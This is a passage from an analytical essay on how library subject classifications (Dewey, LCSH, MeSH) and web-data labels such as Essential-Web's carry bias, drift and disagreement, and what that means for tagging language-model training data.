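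The list also had headings for Jewish, Black and Catholic criminals. A Library official told Berman that readers could find other groups under "Crime and criminals", which the list divided by country. Marshall replied that "Jewish criminals" and "Crime and criminals – Israel" are not comparable. The Library later added headings for Irish American, Italian American and Mexican American criminals, among others. This made the list more even, but Knowlton found no heading for white criminals, so the list still treated white as the default.

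### The case for one shared term

Knowlton quotes the cataloguing theorist Seymour Lubetzky, who called Berman "emotional, bitter and misplaced" for finding sinister political significance in cataloguing, which Lubetzky considered a technical matter. Another reviewer argued that the catalogue's terms mattered less than Berman supposed because specialist bibliographies were far more sophisticated guides to a subject.

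A better defence is that headings bring together books that use different names for the same subject. If three authors write about the same people but call them Gypsies, Roma and Romanies respectively, a reader who searches titles for one of these names will miss two of the books. A single heading gathers all three, and cross-references lead to it from the other names. This works even for readers who dislike the approved term. If one library replaces the term and its neighbour does not, a search for either term across both catalogues finds only some of the books. Marshall herself accepted that libraries could not do without shared lists and that uniform headings were desirable. Bullard cites research showing that professional headings still lead readers to works they would otherwise miss, even with full-text search and user tags.

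This is a good reason to have one term, but it does not settle which one, since cross-references would lead readers to "Romanies" just as well as to "Gipsies". The work of altering cards by hand was once a strong argument for keeping the old term, but that argument weakened after the Library's catalogue moved to computers in 1986.

No choice of term or arrangement would be neutral, either. Mai quotes Melanie Feinberg, another scholar of classification, who argues that every scheme expresses a point of view and that the fault lies in not admitting it. By that standard, developers should publish their tags' definitions and explain the choices behind them, even those they consider purely technical.

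### From Dewey to 23.6 billion web documents

Developers who borrow a library scheme can import these problems. The San Francisco company Essential AI borrowed one for Essential-Web. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025) describes a collection of 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens, with labels in twelve categories for such things as subject, type of page and quality. The team used a large language model to produce example labels and trained a much smaller model on them. The smaller model then labeled the whole collection in about a week on 512 processors.

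For subjects, the team chose the Free Decimal Correspondence (FDC), a public-domain counterpart to Dewey. Someone with an online repository wanted visitors to browse it by Dewey-style numbers, but OCLC, the library organisation that owns Dewey, claims copyright in the descriptions that explain what the numbers mean. John Mark Ockerbloom, a digital library specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, created the FDC in response.

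In Everybody's Libraries' *About the Free Decimal Correspondence*, Ockerbloom explains how he made a substitute for the current Dewey. He started from the out-of-copyright 1922 edition and worked mainly with its whole numbers. He added subjects that were missing or seemed unimportant in 1922, such as computer science, and looked at where libraries now shelve their books. Where possible, he took his wording from LCSH. He consulted the current Dewey only to see which numbers had no subject, so that he could leave those empty too.

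The first version of *Free Decimal Correspondence* appeared on 1 January 2009. That May, Ockerbloom (2009) announced that it had a subject for every whole number that Dewey defines, apart from optional ones. He described it as a spare-time project, suggested it for small collections, and did not plan to maintain it in the long term. The latest version on his page dates from August 2010. About fifteen years later, it supplied the subject labels for one of the largest open collections of training data.

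### How the religion class divides its codes

Ockerbloom wanted his numbers to be compatible with Dewey's, so he also took on Dewey's proportions. Moody Bible Institute's *200-299 (Religion) Dewey Decimal Guide* lists subjects for 88 of the hundred numbers in the religion class, not counting one optional number. The FDC gives the same numbers similar subjects, so it should divide the class the same way, even where its wording differs.

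Essential-Web labels subjects at three levels, which correspond to the first, second and third digits. At the first level, the code 2 covers all of religion. The other two levels divide it as follows:

| Level | Religion in general | The Bible | Christianity | All other religions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Three digits | 17 | 10 | 53 | 8 | 88 |

The Bible has its own column because the Old Testament is also Jewish scripture. Olson put Christianity's share of the class at 80%. With the Bible included, Christianity has 72% of the three-digit codes here, or 89% excluding general works.

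With two digits, a developer can select church history (27) or Christian denominations (28), but can select Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism only together, under "Other religions" (29). The third digit separates Anglicans (283) from Methodists (287), and the history of Christianity in Asia (275) from its history in Africa (276). It also gives Judaism its own code (296), while Islam shares 297 with Babism and the Bahá'í faith, which grew out of Babism.

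Hinduism, Buddhism, Jainism and Sikhism share 294. Taoism, Shinto and the traditional religions of Africa and the Americas fall under 299, which Moody Bible Institute's list calls "New Age religions and other". The full Dewey scheme separates many of these after the decimal point (294.3 for Buddhism and 294.6 for Sikhism, for example), but Essential-Web's labels stop at the third digit.

If a developer tried to build a balanced religious collection by taking the same number of documents from every three-digit code, Christianity would make up 60% of the collection, the Bible another 11%, and all other religions together 9%. These percentages match each subject's share of the codes in the class.

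Some of this unevenness has a practical defence. If most documents in a collection concern Christianity, more Christian codes will keep each group to a manageable size. But on the web, even a minor subject has plenty of documents. Essential-Web reports that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of its source, yet the code for mathematics picked out 116 million documents. A religion with a tenth as many would have more than 11 million, enough for a code of its own.

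Developers who only want to filter data can compensate for a broad code by running a classifier on the documents it selects. In one experiment, researchers selected everything under mathematics and then used a specialised classifier to find the best documents. Someone looking for Buddhist texts could do the same with the broad code 294.

### Dewey's optional arrangement

Dewey's editors offer libraries another way to divide the class within the same range of numbers, set out in *Optional arrangement for the Bible and specific religions*. Hinduism moves to 223–225 and Buddhism to 227–228, while Islam gets the 280s and most of the 290s. Christianity goes from 53 numbers to 28, and other religions from 8 to about 40, counting every number in the ranges the schedule sets aside for them.

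So having only a hundred numbers does not make the imbalance unavoidable. But the new arrangement has imbalances too. Judaism still has only one number to itself, 251, and number 239 covers Basque, Sumerian, African, Native American, Polynesian and several other religions.

The option also shows why a developer may find it hard to correct a coarse vocabulary later. A library that has classified a book at 294.3 can look up its new number, 227. Essential-Web's label is only 294, which could become any number from 223 to 229. The developer would have to relabel the documents under 294, but not the rest of the collection.

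### What a model would learn from each kind of bias

Essential-Web's developers used their labels to filter for documents on mathematics, computer code, medicine and science, and trained models on the results. They did not test the labels as tags for conditional training, so any claim about what a model would learn from such tags is an inference from how conditional training works.

The wording of a tag can't directly affect the model if the tag is an arbitrary token. An older edition of Dewey, *Tables (Volume 1)*, has "Mohammedanism" where Moody Bible Institute's list has "Islam". If a developer uses a new token for class 297 and changes only the class's description, every training example stays the same, and so does the model. Gao and colleagues' results with random web addresses are consistent with this for training efficiency.

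If the tag is readable text, the model also applies what it has learned about those words elsewhere. "Mohammedanism" presumably appears mostly in older books by Western outsiders, so a model might write about Islam in a more dated way under that tag. Tagged documents would also teach the model how the word is used as a tag, and after millions of them the older associations might fade. Those associations should therefore have the most effect on rare tags, where the model has fewer tagged documents to learn from.

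A tag's wording could also affect training indirectly, even if an arbitrary token replaces its name in the training data, because the labeller may read the name. A language model asked to find documents about "Mohammedanism" might choose more old books and fewer modern news reports than one asked about "Islam". The model being trained would then learn to associate the tag with a different set of documents.

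The effect of a tag's place in the hierarchy depends on how the developer writes the tag. If every subject has a separate token, the tags don't show that women's status once came between etiquette and outcast races. But if the developer puts all three levels in front of a document, such as 2, 29 and 297 for Islam, 29 appears before texts on Islam, Judaism, Buddhism and every other non-Christian religion. The model would associate 29 with whatever sets those texts apart from Christian ones, and this might affect what it writes under 297. Writing the code as ordinary digits could have a similar effect, because the numbers for these religions share their first two digits.

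The unmarked default could do more harm in training than in a library, especially if each document gets only one tag. Suppose a set of 1,000 profiles of scientists includes 300 about women. If a labeller tags 200 of those "women scientists" and everything else "scientists", the general tag covers 700 men and 100 women. Women then make up 12.5% of its profiles, compared with 30% of the whole set. A model with "scientists" pinned would learn to write about women less often than if the narrower tag had never existed.

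Amplifying the tag would make this worse. If the model writes about a woman 30% of the time without a tag and 12.5% of the time with it, amplification at γ = 1.5 lowers the 12.5% to about 8%. The grouping causes all of this, so it would happen even if both tags were random strings.

A library can avoid the problem by giving a book both headings, and a developer can do the same with tags. If all 1,000 profiles carry "scientists" and the 200 also carry "women scientists", 30% of the profiles under the general tag are still of women. Essential-Web allows only one secondary label in each category, and it is optional. Developers who add a tag for a neglected group therefore need to check what is left under the general tag.

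Dearnaley's proposed "deceit" tag also has an unmarked default, since all other sentences stay untagged. If the labeller recognises crude scams but misses polite evasions in corporate prose, the model will learn those evasions as ordinary text, and forbidding the tag would not prevent them.

Uneven detail limits what an operator can select by tag. Suppose 60% of the documents under 294 concern Hinduism, 30% Buddhism, and 10% Jainism and Sikhism. If an operator pins 294 and the prompt doesn't narrow the topic further, the model will mostly write about Hinduism. Someone who wants a Methodist text can pin 287, but someone who wants a Sikh text has to name Sikhism in the prompt. That will often work, but it leaves the choice to whoever writes the prompt.

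The librarians' argument for one shared term also applies to training tags. If a developer tags old documents "Gipsies" and new ones "Romanies", the model learns two tags from two sets of writing. A library can link the terms with a cross-reference, but in conditional training nothing connects them unless the developer gives both sets of documents the same tag. The argument therefore supports keeping the documents under one tag, but not keeping a disliked word, because the developer can train on an arbitrary token and show users any name they prefer.

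### An experiment to separate wording from grouping

Researchers could test the claims about wording by training several small models on the same documents in the same order. Documents on Islam would carry the tag "Islam" for one model, "Mohammedanism" for another, and a random string for a third. They would then train three more models with the same tag names but group the documents differently, for example by moving news reports about war out of the tag. Models as small as Korbak and colleagues' would be enough for a first attempt.

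Each model would continue neutral openings such as "The family next door" with the tag pinned. People who did not know which tag had produced a text would then judge how dated or hostile it was and whether it mentioned war. If only grouping matters, the three names should give similar results within each grouping. Wording matters too if the results differ between the readable names. The researchers would need to repeat each run from several random starting points, because models trained on identical data also differ somewhat by chance.

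Those comparisons keep the labels fixed. To measure the indirect effect of wording, the researchers could have a labeller choose the documents again under each name, then train a model on each set of choices, using the same arbitrary token as the tag every time. Any consistent difference between those models would come from the labeller's choices.

The unmarked default needs a separate test that compares two models, one trained on profiles with a single tag each and the other on profiles with every tag that applies. If the training profiles match the imaginary collection above, women should appear in about 12.5% of the profiles the first model generates with "scientists" pinned, and in 30% of the second's.

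## How a tag's meaning varies between labellers and over time

A model learns a tag from the documents that carry it, so in practice the tag means whatever the labeller applied it to. Another labeller using the same definition would choose somewhat different documents, and the same labeller might do so ten years later. Librarians have measured both kinds of variation.

### How often trained indexers agree

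The US National Library of Medicine runs MEDLINE, a database of articles from medical journals. Its indexers read each article and assign terms from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a controlled vocabulary with more than 27,000 headings. Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, found 760 articles that had gone through this process twice, and compared the two sets of terms using Hooper's measure:

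consistency = A / (A + M + N)

Here A is the number of terms that both indexers used, M the number that only the first used, and N the number that only the second used. If two indexers each assign ten terms and have seven in common, their consistency is 7 / (7 + 3 + 3), or 54%.

Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, set these results beside those of a program that the library uses to suggest terms:

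| Type of term | Two indexers, 1983 | Program and indexer, 2014 | Program and indexer, selected journals, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checktags | 74.7% | 62.0% | 70.9% |
| Places | 56.6% | 41.5% | 57.2% |
| Other headings | 48.2% | 35.2% | 48.9% |
| All headings | 55.4% | 40.9% | 54.0% |

Checktags are a short list of terms, such as "Male" or "Pregnancy", that indexers must consider for every article. For the ordinary subject headings, 48.2% means that two indexers who each assigned ten would have six or seven in common. Two smaller studies, from 1968 and 1975, had found 46% and 48% for all headings together.

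Funk and Reid thought MEDLINE, with its highly trained indexers and strict quality control, was probably as good as manual indexing got. The indexers agreed more on an article's central subject than on its side points. Headings for anatomy, organisms and chemicals were unusually common in articles with high agreement, while headings for techniques, psychology and health care were unusually common in articles with low agreement. This suggests that a tag for mice would have a more consistent meaning than a tag for deceit.

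The 2014 figures don't come from independent judgements. In the selected journals, the program produced a first draft and a person corrected it, so part of the agreement comes from suggestions the person left unchanged. Across all journals, indexers consulted the program for 62% of their work.

Some disagreement need not ruin a tag. If a fraction e of the documents under a tag got there through random mistakes, the model learns a mixture:

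p(x | tag) = (1 − e) · p(x | correctly tagged text) + e · p(x | other text)

Suppose star ratings appear in 50% of real reviews and 5% of other texts. If e is 0.2, meaning that 20% of the documents tagged "review" are other texts, star ratings appear in 41% of the tagged documents. The tag is still associated with star ratings, but more weakly than if every tagged document were a review.

### How often people choose the same word

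Indexers choose from a common list, but the people studied by Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* came up with their own words for objects in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, two people had a less than 20% chance of favouring the same term. The team's 1983 study, quoted by Durusau, reported similar figures for objects that included recipes for main courses.

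The team therefore estimated that a system that recognises only its designer's favourite word will fail in 80–90% of attempts in many common situations. Their remedy was to accept as many alternative words as possible. They report, in a passage that Durusau also quotes, that large lists of aliases made people three to five times as likely to succeed.

Operators who pin tags will have the same trouble. Someone who wants calm, factual text might look for "neutral", "objective" or "encyclopedic", and a developer can make all three aliases for one tag without changing the model. Aliases help people find a tag, but they don't make labellers apply it consistently. Two labellers who both accept the word "deceit" can still disagree about whether a particular advertisement is deceitful.

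### Agreement among language models

Essential-Web's developers used language models as labellers, and measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa (κ). This statistic corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of documents on which two labellers agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as it usually does. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two labellers agree on 76% of documents and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52.

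*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* gives scores for several candidates for the role of "teacher", the model whose labels would train the small final labeller. On 2,017 random web documents, the chosen teacher (Qwen2.5-32B) and the highest-scoring candidate (DeepSeek-V3) did as follows:

| Category | Chosen teacher | Highest-scoring candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, one digit | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Subject, two digits | 0.81 | 0.86 |
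| Subject, three digits | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Educational level | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Depth of reasoning | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The team chose the teacher because it was faster. The teacher averaged 0.74 across all twelve categories, and the small labeller trained on its output came within 3% of that.

As with the medical indexers, the models agree less as the categories get finer. They seldom differ over whether a page is about religion or science, but differ much more often over the third digit. They also agree less when a label requires judging quality. A tag for technically correct text appeals to developers who want a reliable model, but its meaning is the least settled of the six.

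The scoring was fairly lenient, because any shared label counted as agreement, even if it was one model's main label and the other's secondary one. For example, two models counted as agreeing if one labelled a page physics first and mathematics second, and the other labelled it mathematics first and economics second. The calculation of P_e allows for this, but the models may disagree more on main labels, which would affect a developer who trained on those alone.

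A more serious limitation is that the reference labels came from two other language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the scores measure how far models agree with one another. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* treats a high κ as a sign that the definitions are clear, but models trained on much the same web text could also share a misconception and agree on the wrong label. All of these models date from 2024. Newer ones may agree more often, but they could still share mistakes.

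The team did make one comparison with human judgement. People chose 42 web addresses where they judged at least 90% of the content to be mathematics. The teacher gave the mathematics label to 98% of the 16,199 documents from those addresses, but to only 0.5% of the whole sample. Results for computer code were nearly as good. However, both subjects have fairly clear boundaries, and the test used sites that were obvious examples of them.

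Where the boundary is less obvious, two good labellers can apply the same tag to different documents. The team ran its labels over FineMath 3+, a collection that other developers had built with their own mathematics classifier. Only 61.9% of the documents received the mathematics label as a first or second choice. Many of the others received physics, economics or applied physics. The FineMath classifier targets high school and early university mathematics wherever it occurs, so the two classifiers can disagree without either being wrong. A model trained on one classifier's labels would learn a different "mathematics" tag from a model trained on the other's.

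### When a labeller mistakes a dialect for rudeness

Errors do the most harm when they fall mainly on one group of writers. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found in 2021 that reducing a model's automatic toxicity scores also made it worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong reductions, people often disagreed with the scorer about the texts it still rated as highly toxic. The scorer had probably treated some harmless features of those dialects as signs of abuse. Newer labellers may do this less, but high average agreement would not reveal the problem, since a dialect may make up only a small part of the test documents.

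Suppose 5% of the sentences in a corpus are in a certain dialect, and that they are no ruder than the rest. If a labeller tags 20% of the dialect sentences "bad", compared with 5% of the others, the dialect will make up 17% of the sentences tagged "bad" and 4.2% of those tagged "good".

With "good" pinned, the model would write in the dialect only slightly less often than it should. The effect on monitoring would be larger. If the developer uses the probability of the "bad" tag as a warning, as Dearnaley proposed for deceit, the model would give that tag a probability of about 20% for sentences in this dialect and 5% for others, so the warning would go off far more often for people who write in the dialect.

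A developer can check for this before training by having speakers of the dialect label a sample and comparing their labels with the labeller's. The comparison has to cover each dialect separately, because good results on the other 95% of sentences would hide the problem.

### How library categories changed over decades

Even a widely trusted labeller works with the categories of its time. In 1971, Berman suggested changes to 225 Library of Congress headings. Knowlton found that by July 2003 the Library had changed 88 of them (39%) almost exactly as Berman suggested and 54 (24%) in part, and had left 80 (36%) unchanged. These counts don't account for the other three headings.

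Many changes took a long time. The Library replaced "Negroes" in 1975 and "Race question" in 1982, dropped "Jewish question" in 1984, and replaced the subdivision "Mixed bloods" in 1991. If a model had been trained on the 1971 list, at least 142 of these 225 categories would no longer have matched the Library's by 2003. Berman had selected headings he found objectionable, so the rate of change for ordinary ones was presumably much lower.

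The Library dealt with the problems behind some of the 80 unchanged headings in other ways. Berman had wanted more subdivisions under "Woman" to make up for the use of "Man" to mean everyone, but the Library instead adopted "Human beings" for the general sense. A program could not have made some of the other changes by swapping one term for another, because they split one heading into several. By 2003, books once under "Negroes" could belong under "African Americans", under "Blacks" with the name of a country, or, if they dealt with a mostly Black country, under headings for the country alone.

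A category can also move within a classification while keeping its name. Tennis (2012), in *The Strange Case of Eugenics*, followed eugenics, the movement to "improve" human populations through selective breeding, from its first appearance in Dewey's seventh edition, in 1911, to the twenty-third. The historian Diane Paul describes the path he traced as a move from science to non-science. A library that doesn't reclassify its old books will have early works on eugenics among the sciences and later ones elsewhere.

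Tennis uses the term "collocative integrity" for a scheme's ability to keep works on one subject together as the scheme changes. New subdivisions can also weaken this ability, because later books go into them while earlier ones stay in the undivided class. This separates the older meaning of the subject from the newer one.

Some subjects are reclassified much more often than others. Melodie Fox, in *Subjects in Doubt*, found that Dewey's treatment of intersex people had changed in 14 of its 23 editions, including every edition since the twelfth. The subject had its own class, lost it, got it back and lost it again. Wan-Chen Lee reported in a 2016 special issue of *Knowledge Organization* that the numbers for eugenics were more stable in a Chinese and a Japanese classification than in Dewey. Such stability can mean that a subject's meaning has held steady, or that nobody has revised the class.

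Cataloguers may not follow the current edition even when they have it. Tennis (2013), in *Collocative Integrity and Our Many Varied Subjects*, proposed a way to check. He took records whose first subject heading was "Eugenics", inferred from each record's control number the year the book was catalogued, and compared its Dewey number with the scheme's placement of eugenics at that time. Developers could compare labels with the rules then in force in much the same way, if they record when the labeller processed each document and which version of the rules it used.

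### What a trained model keeps

In one respect, tagged training data should drift less than a library catalogue. Generations of cataloguers worked on the Library of Congress's records under different rules. A single model labelled all of Essential-Web in about a week, so it applied the same definitions to a page from 2013 as to one from 2024.

But training then fixes that one week's understanding in the model's weights. Suppose a developer tags medical pages as technically correct, and doctors later abandon a treatment the pages recommend. The tag stays associated with the old advice, and an operator who pins it gets that advice with more confidence than it now deserves. Users could also change their minds about what counts as an insult, and the "good" tag would still reflect their earlier view.

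A labeller can keep up with such changes if its developers retrain it. The National Library of Medicine's program uses machine learning to suggest twelve common checktags, and Mork and colleagues report that this component learns only from articles indexed in the previous three years. Its suggestions for new articles therefore follow recent practice, but they do not change the older records.

A developer who keeps the old labels for old documents and uses a new labeller for recent ones brings back the library's problem, because a tag may have one meaning for text from before 2025 and another for text from after. The model could learn both meanings, since a document's language gives some clue to its age, but an operator who pinned the tag could not tell which one applied. To measure how much the two labellers disagree, the developer can have both label the same few thousand documents and calculate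 κ for each tag. A low κ for a tag is a reason to relabel all the documents.

Another option is to give each version of a tag its own token, so that "insult" as labelled in 2025 and "insult" as labelled in 2027 stay separate. Keskar and colleagues' dated web addresses suggest that a model can learn such distinctions. Medical librarians already do something similar by hand. They moved the search word "Allspice" from one plant heading to another, for example, and a history note lists which heading searchers should use for which years.

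### Renaming and merging tags

The National Library of Medicine revises MeSH every year and updates MEDLINE's existing records to match. Its practice shows that a program can carry out some revisions, while others need someone to read the documents again. When a language model has been trained on tags, the developer can handle some revisions by adding an alias, an entry in a table that translates the name a user chooses into the tag used in training. Other revisions require changing the labels and retraining the model.

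Renaming is the simplest kind of change. In 2003 the National Library of Medicine renamed "Pineal Body" to "Pineal Gland", according to its *Annual MEDLINE/PubMed Year-End Processing Activities (YEP)*. The library changed the heading on every record since 1966 and kept the old name as a cross-reference, so either name finds the same articles. In 2025 it replaced "Commitment of Mentally Ill" with "Commitment of Persons with Psychiatric Disorders", according to *Zmiany w MeSH w 2025* (2025), a list of changes from a Polish university library. For a model, an alias is enough to handle such changes, since the documents under the tag stay the same.

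An apparent renaming can change what a tag means. For 2004, the library changed "Blacks" to "African Americans" on every record that had it, because most of those articles concerned the United States. If a record also had a heading for another country, the library added a broader heading, "African Continental Ancestry Group", so an article on Black patients in Britain would have ended up under both. Searches for "Blacks" also now went to the broader heading, so they no longer retrieved the same articles.

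If a developer made that change with an alias, users who chose "African Americans" would get text that the model had learned to write partly from documents about people in other countries. Before using an alias, a developer should check a sample of the old tag's documents against the new name. If many do not fit, the documents need new labels.

Merging is harder for an existing model but still possible without retraining. In 2004 and 2005 the library abolished five specific types of review article and pointed their names to the single type "Review". A program can do the same to training labels without rereading anything. But a model that has already learned two tags, A and B, has no tag for the combination. Its developer can get one by averaging the model's predictions under each:

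p(next token | context, A or B) = w · p(next token | context, A) + (1 − w) · p(next token | context, B)

Here w is the probability that the text belongs to A, given the context and the fact that it belongs to one of the two. It starts as A's share of their combined documents and changes as the context makes A or B more likely. Using both tags at once doubles the computation needed to generate text. Choosing one of the two tags at random for each new text, in proportion to their documents, takes less computation and, without a prompt, produces the same mixture over many texts. Both methods assume that no document carries both tags.

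If the aim is to forbid the merged category, the developer can block both old tags. It's also worth keeping the original labels in the dataset so that a later developer can undo the merger. If someone overwrites them, the only way to recover them is to label the data again.

### Splitting tags and adding new ones

An alias cannot split a tag. In 2005 the library decided that "Seals" was ambiguous and replaced it with "Seals, Earless" on all records. It then had to find the articles about fur seals or sea lions and give them those headings. A developer could point the names "earless seals" and "fur seals" to a model's old tag for seals, but both names would then produce the same mixture of the two, just as the broad code 294 produces a mixture of Hinduism and Buddhism.

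Splitting a tag properly means relabelling only the documents that carry it, then training the model further. Some of that training could happen after the main run, but tags introduced late may steer the model less well, as they did in Korbak and colleagues' experiments.

When a tag is split, the developer also has to decide what to do with the old name. After splitting "Shrimp" into four headings in 2003, the library stopped linking the word to any heading, because it could mean several of them. A developer could likewise make the old name return an error or ask the user to choose. Redirecting it to the largest new tag without notice would be more convenient, but some users would get something they had not asked for.

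Completely new tags require the most work, because suitable documents may be anywhere in the collection. The library usually does not add them to older records. When it introduced "Abdominal Fat" for 2006, a search for those words found 5,573 records that already had headings, and the library added the new heading to none of them. Readers who wanted the older articles had to search for those words or for "Adipose Tissue", the heading that indexers had used until then.

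The National Library of Medicine does make exceptions. Its *Annual MeSH Processing for 2025* (2024) announced that the library would apply the new type "Scoping Review" to articles dating back to 2020, when the term first appeared in MEDLINE, and extend "Network Meta-Analysis" back to 2017.

In conditional training, following the library's usual practice of applying a new tag only to new documents would be risky. The model would learn recent style and subjects as part of the tag's meaning, because all the tagged text would be recent. It would also train on older documents of the same kind without the tag, so forbidding the tag would not suppress what it had learned from them.

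Abandoned tags have the opposite problem. For 2026, the National Library of Medicine stopped applying the publication types "Seminal Article" and "Clinical Conference" to new records but will leave them on existing ones. A reader can allow for that, but a model trained on such data would learn to associate the tags with old writing. A developer who drops a tag should therefore remove it from all documents before the next training run.

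### The cost of labelling again

Castillo and colleagues estimate how much computing relabelling would take. Preparing the labelled data for their larger model, MANCELLE-3B, took 5–10% of the project's computing. The share was that low because they trained repeatedly on only 54 billion tokens of text, for about 500 billion tokens in all, and the labeller processes each document only once. They estimate that labelling would have taken about half as much computing as pretraining if they had used new text throughout.

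That proportion depends on the sizes of the two models. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, and about six to train on it. Castillo and colleagues extracted their labels with a model of about 4 billion parameters and trained one of about 3 billion, so the rule gives

(2 × 4) / (6 × 3) = 0.44

or 44%, which is close to their estimate. If a labeller with 0.5 billion parameters, like Essential-Web's, prepared data for a model with 100 billion, the same calculation would give less than 0.2%. Real systems have overheads that the rule ignores, but labelling would still be a minor expense next to training.

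Small labellers need training, however. Essential-Web's learned from the labels that a model 64 times its size gave to 104.6 million documents. Without such training, even a model with 14 billion parameters reached an average κ of only 0.53. When a developer redefines a tag, the large model has to label new examples and the small one has to learn from them before relabelling can begin.

Retraining the main model is usually the greatest expense. Castillo and colleagues see this as a major weakness of lists that people choose in advance, because a developer who later needs a missing tag has to restart the whole process. They instead take their vocabulary from another model's internal features.

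In a hand-written list, renaming or merging tags takes less work than splitting or adding them, so the two kinds of change suit different timetables. Developers can rename or merge tags as soon as they agree on the change, and save splits and new tags for the next full training run, as Dearnaley suggested for revisions in general. In the meantime, they can keep the proposed definitions with a few hundred labelled examples of each, and test whether labellers agree on them. If two labellers can't agree on a proposed tag, the problem is much easier to deal with before training than after.

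## What happens to subjects without a tag

Some subjects wait for a tag because developers save new tags for the next full training run. Others never get one, because nobody proposes it or because whoever controls the list rejects it. When developers extract a vocabulary from a model, a frequency cut-off can also remove rare subjects. Documents on these subjects usually stay in the training data, and the model learns from them under whatever tag they do carry.

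The effect on a subject without its own tag depends on which tag its documents receive instead. A small religion may share a tag with a much larger one. A kind of harmful text may be tagged "good" because nobody told the labeller to look for it. A document that fits no other tag may go under "other". The calculations below assume that the model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training text. No real model does, so the calculations give only the direction and rough size of each effect.

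### A small tradition under a broad tag

Suppose 95% of the documents tagged "religion" are Christian and 5% are Sikh. If an operator pins the tag and supplies an opening that is equally likely in both traditions, about 5% of the resulting texts will be Sikh.

A more specific prompt helps. Say it mentions a communal kitchen, and such a mention is ten times as likely in the Sikh documents. The odds of Sikh to Christian rise from 5:95 to 50:95, which gives a Sikh share of

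50 / (50 + 95) = 0.34

or 34%. Stronger clues raise it further:

| How many times likelier the prompt is in Sikh documents | Sikh share of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

Naming the religion in the prompt would probably be a strong enough clue for the bottom row. A separate tag would bring the share near 100% even with a neutral prompt, apart from labelling mistakes.

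Amplifying the broad tag would not help. Pinning "religion" makes Sikh and Christian texts more likely by the same factor, so amplifying that effect leaves the split between them at 5 to 95, at least if the model chooses a tradition in one step. In practice the model chooses word by word, and Fan and colleagues warn that amplified output no longer follows a faithful probability distribution.

Operators often lower a model's temperature setting, which makes likely words even likelier and can worsen the imbalance. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a single word determined the choice of tradition, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the Sikh share from 5% to about 1.5%.

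Someone who finds no suitable tag might set none. If their prompt is short, the model may then misjudge what kind of text they want. In tests by Higuchi and colleagues, tag-trained models were worse than an ordinary model at inferring this from a short untagged prompt.

### A harm that nobody listed

Now suppose a labeller tags 1% of a corpus "bad", for insults and leaked personal data, and tags the rest "good". Texts promoting quack cures make up 0.5% of the corpus. Nobody listed them as a harm, so they all carry the "good" tag. With "good" pinned, their share of the output is

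0.5 / (100 − 1) = 0.0051

or about 0.51%. Pinning the tag gets rid of the insults and leaves the quackery slightly more common than before, because it is now part of a smaller total. Prompts matter here too. If a sick person's question is 100 times as likely to appear in a text promoting quack cures as in other "good" text, about 34% of the answers will promote one.

The developer might not detect any of this if its tests use the same tools that assigned the tags, as in Korbak and colleagues' study. Checking the probability of the "bad" tag wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model has learned that quack cures follow the "good" tag.

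The labeller would catch some unlisted harms by accident. If half of the texts promoting quack cures also insulted doctors, the labeller would tag those "bad", and pinning "good" would leave only 0.25%. Gaps in the list therefore matter most for harms that usually appear in polite, well-written prose. If the developer added quack cures to the list and the labeller found 90% of them, about 0.05% would remain.

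Describing the tag accurately to operators would also help. "Good" in this example means the labeller found no insults or personal data. An operator who instead read "no listed harm found" would be less likely to rely on it for medical advice.

### What goes under "other"

A residual category such as "other" spares labellers from forcing a document into a tag that does not fit, but it puts different subjects under one label. Suppose 20 minor subjects each supply 5% of the documents tagged "other". If an operator pins that tag and uses a neutral prompt, each subject will appear in about 5% of the generated texts, and the operator has no tag for requesting a particular one. Forbidding "other" to suppress one subject also suppresses the remaining 19.

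The meaning of "other" depends on the rest of the list. If 20 equally common subjects are tagged "other" and the developer gives five of them their own tags, each remaining subject's share of "other" rises from 5% to 6.7%. A model trained on the new labels will write different text under "other", even though nobody has edited the tag's definition.

The best-known account of such categories comes from outside librarianship. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and not bad in itself, but they call it an ethical choice, and a dangerous one. One system they study, the International Classification of Diseases, gives entries only to diseases common enough to matter statistically. That rule is sensible for counting causes of death, but it does little for a patient with a rare disease.

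In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) gives everyday examples from surveys, such as "none of the above", "not applicable" and "etc.", and notes that things become residual for many reasons. In a training corpus, one page may concern a subject the list lacks, another may cover three subjects equally, and a third may be too garbled for the labeller to read. If all three carry the tag "other", the model learns to associate subjects missing from the list with garbled text. Separate tags for "no matching subject", "several subjects" and "unreadable" would avoid this with little extra work.

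Star also suggests that including people's lived experience might ease what she calls moral gridlock in large information systems. For a tag vocabulary, that could mean showing documents from the residual category to people who know the subjects and asking them what tag they would have looked for.

A residual category lets maintainers count the documents that fit no named tag and see what the list is missing. If the labeller must always choose a named tag, those documents are scattered among others that do fit.

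### Vocabularies made to fill gaps

Libraries have often responded to gaps by adding a second vocabulary, made by people who know the neglected subject. *Increasing the Discoverability of LGBTQ+ Materials* (Tanaka, Michael and Slutskaya, 2024) cites an estimate that as many as thirty gay and lesbian thesauri, heading lists and classification schemes appeared worldwide between 1975 and 1995. A prominent one today is the Homosaurus, an international vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms that grew out of a 1997 thesaurus. At the time of the study it had 1,795 terms, only 485 of which had an equivalent in LCSH.

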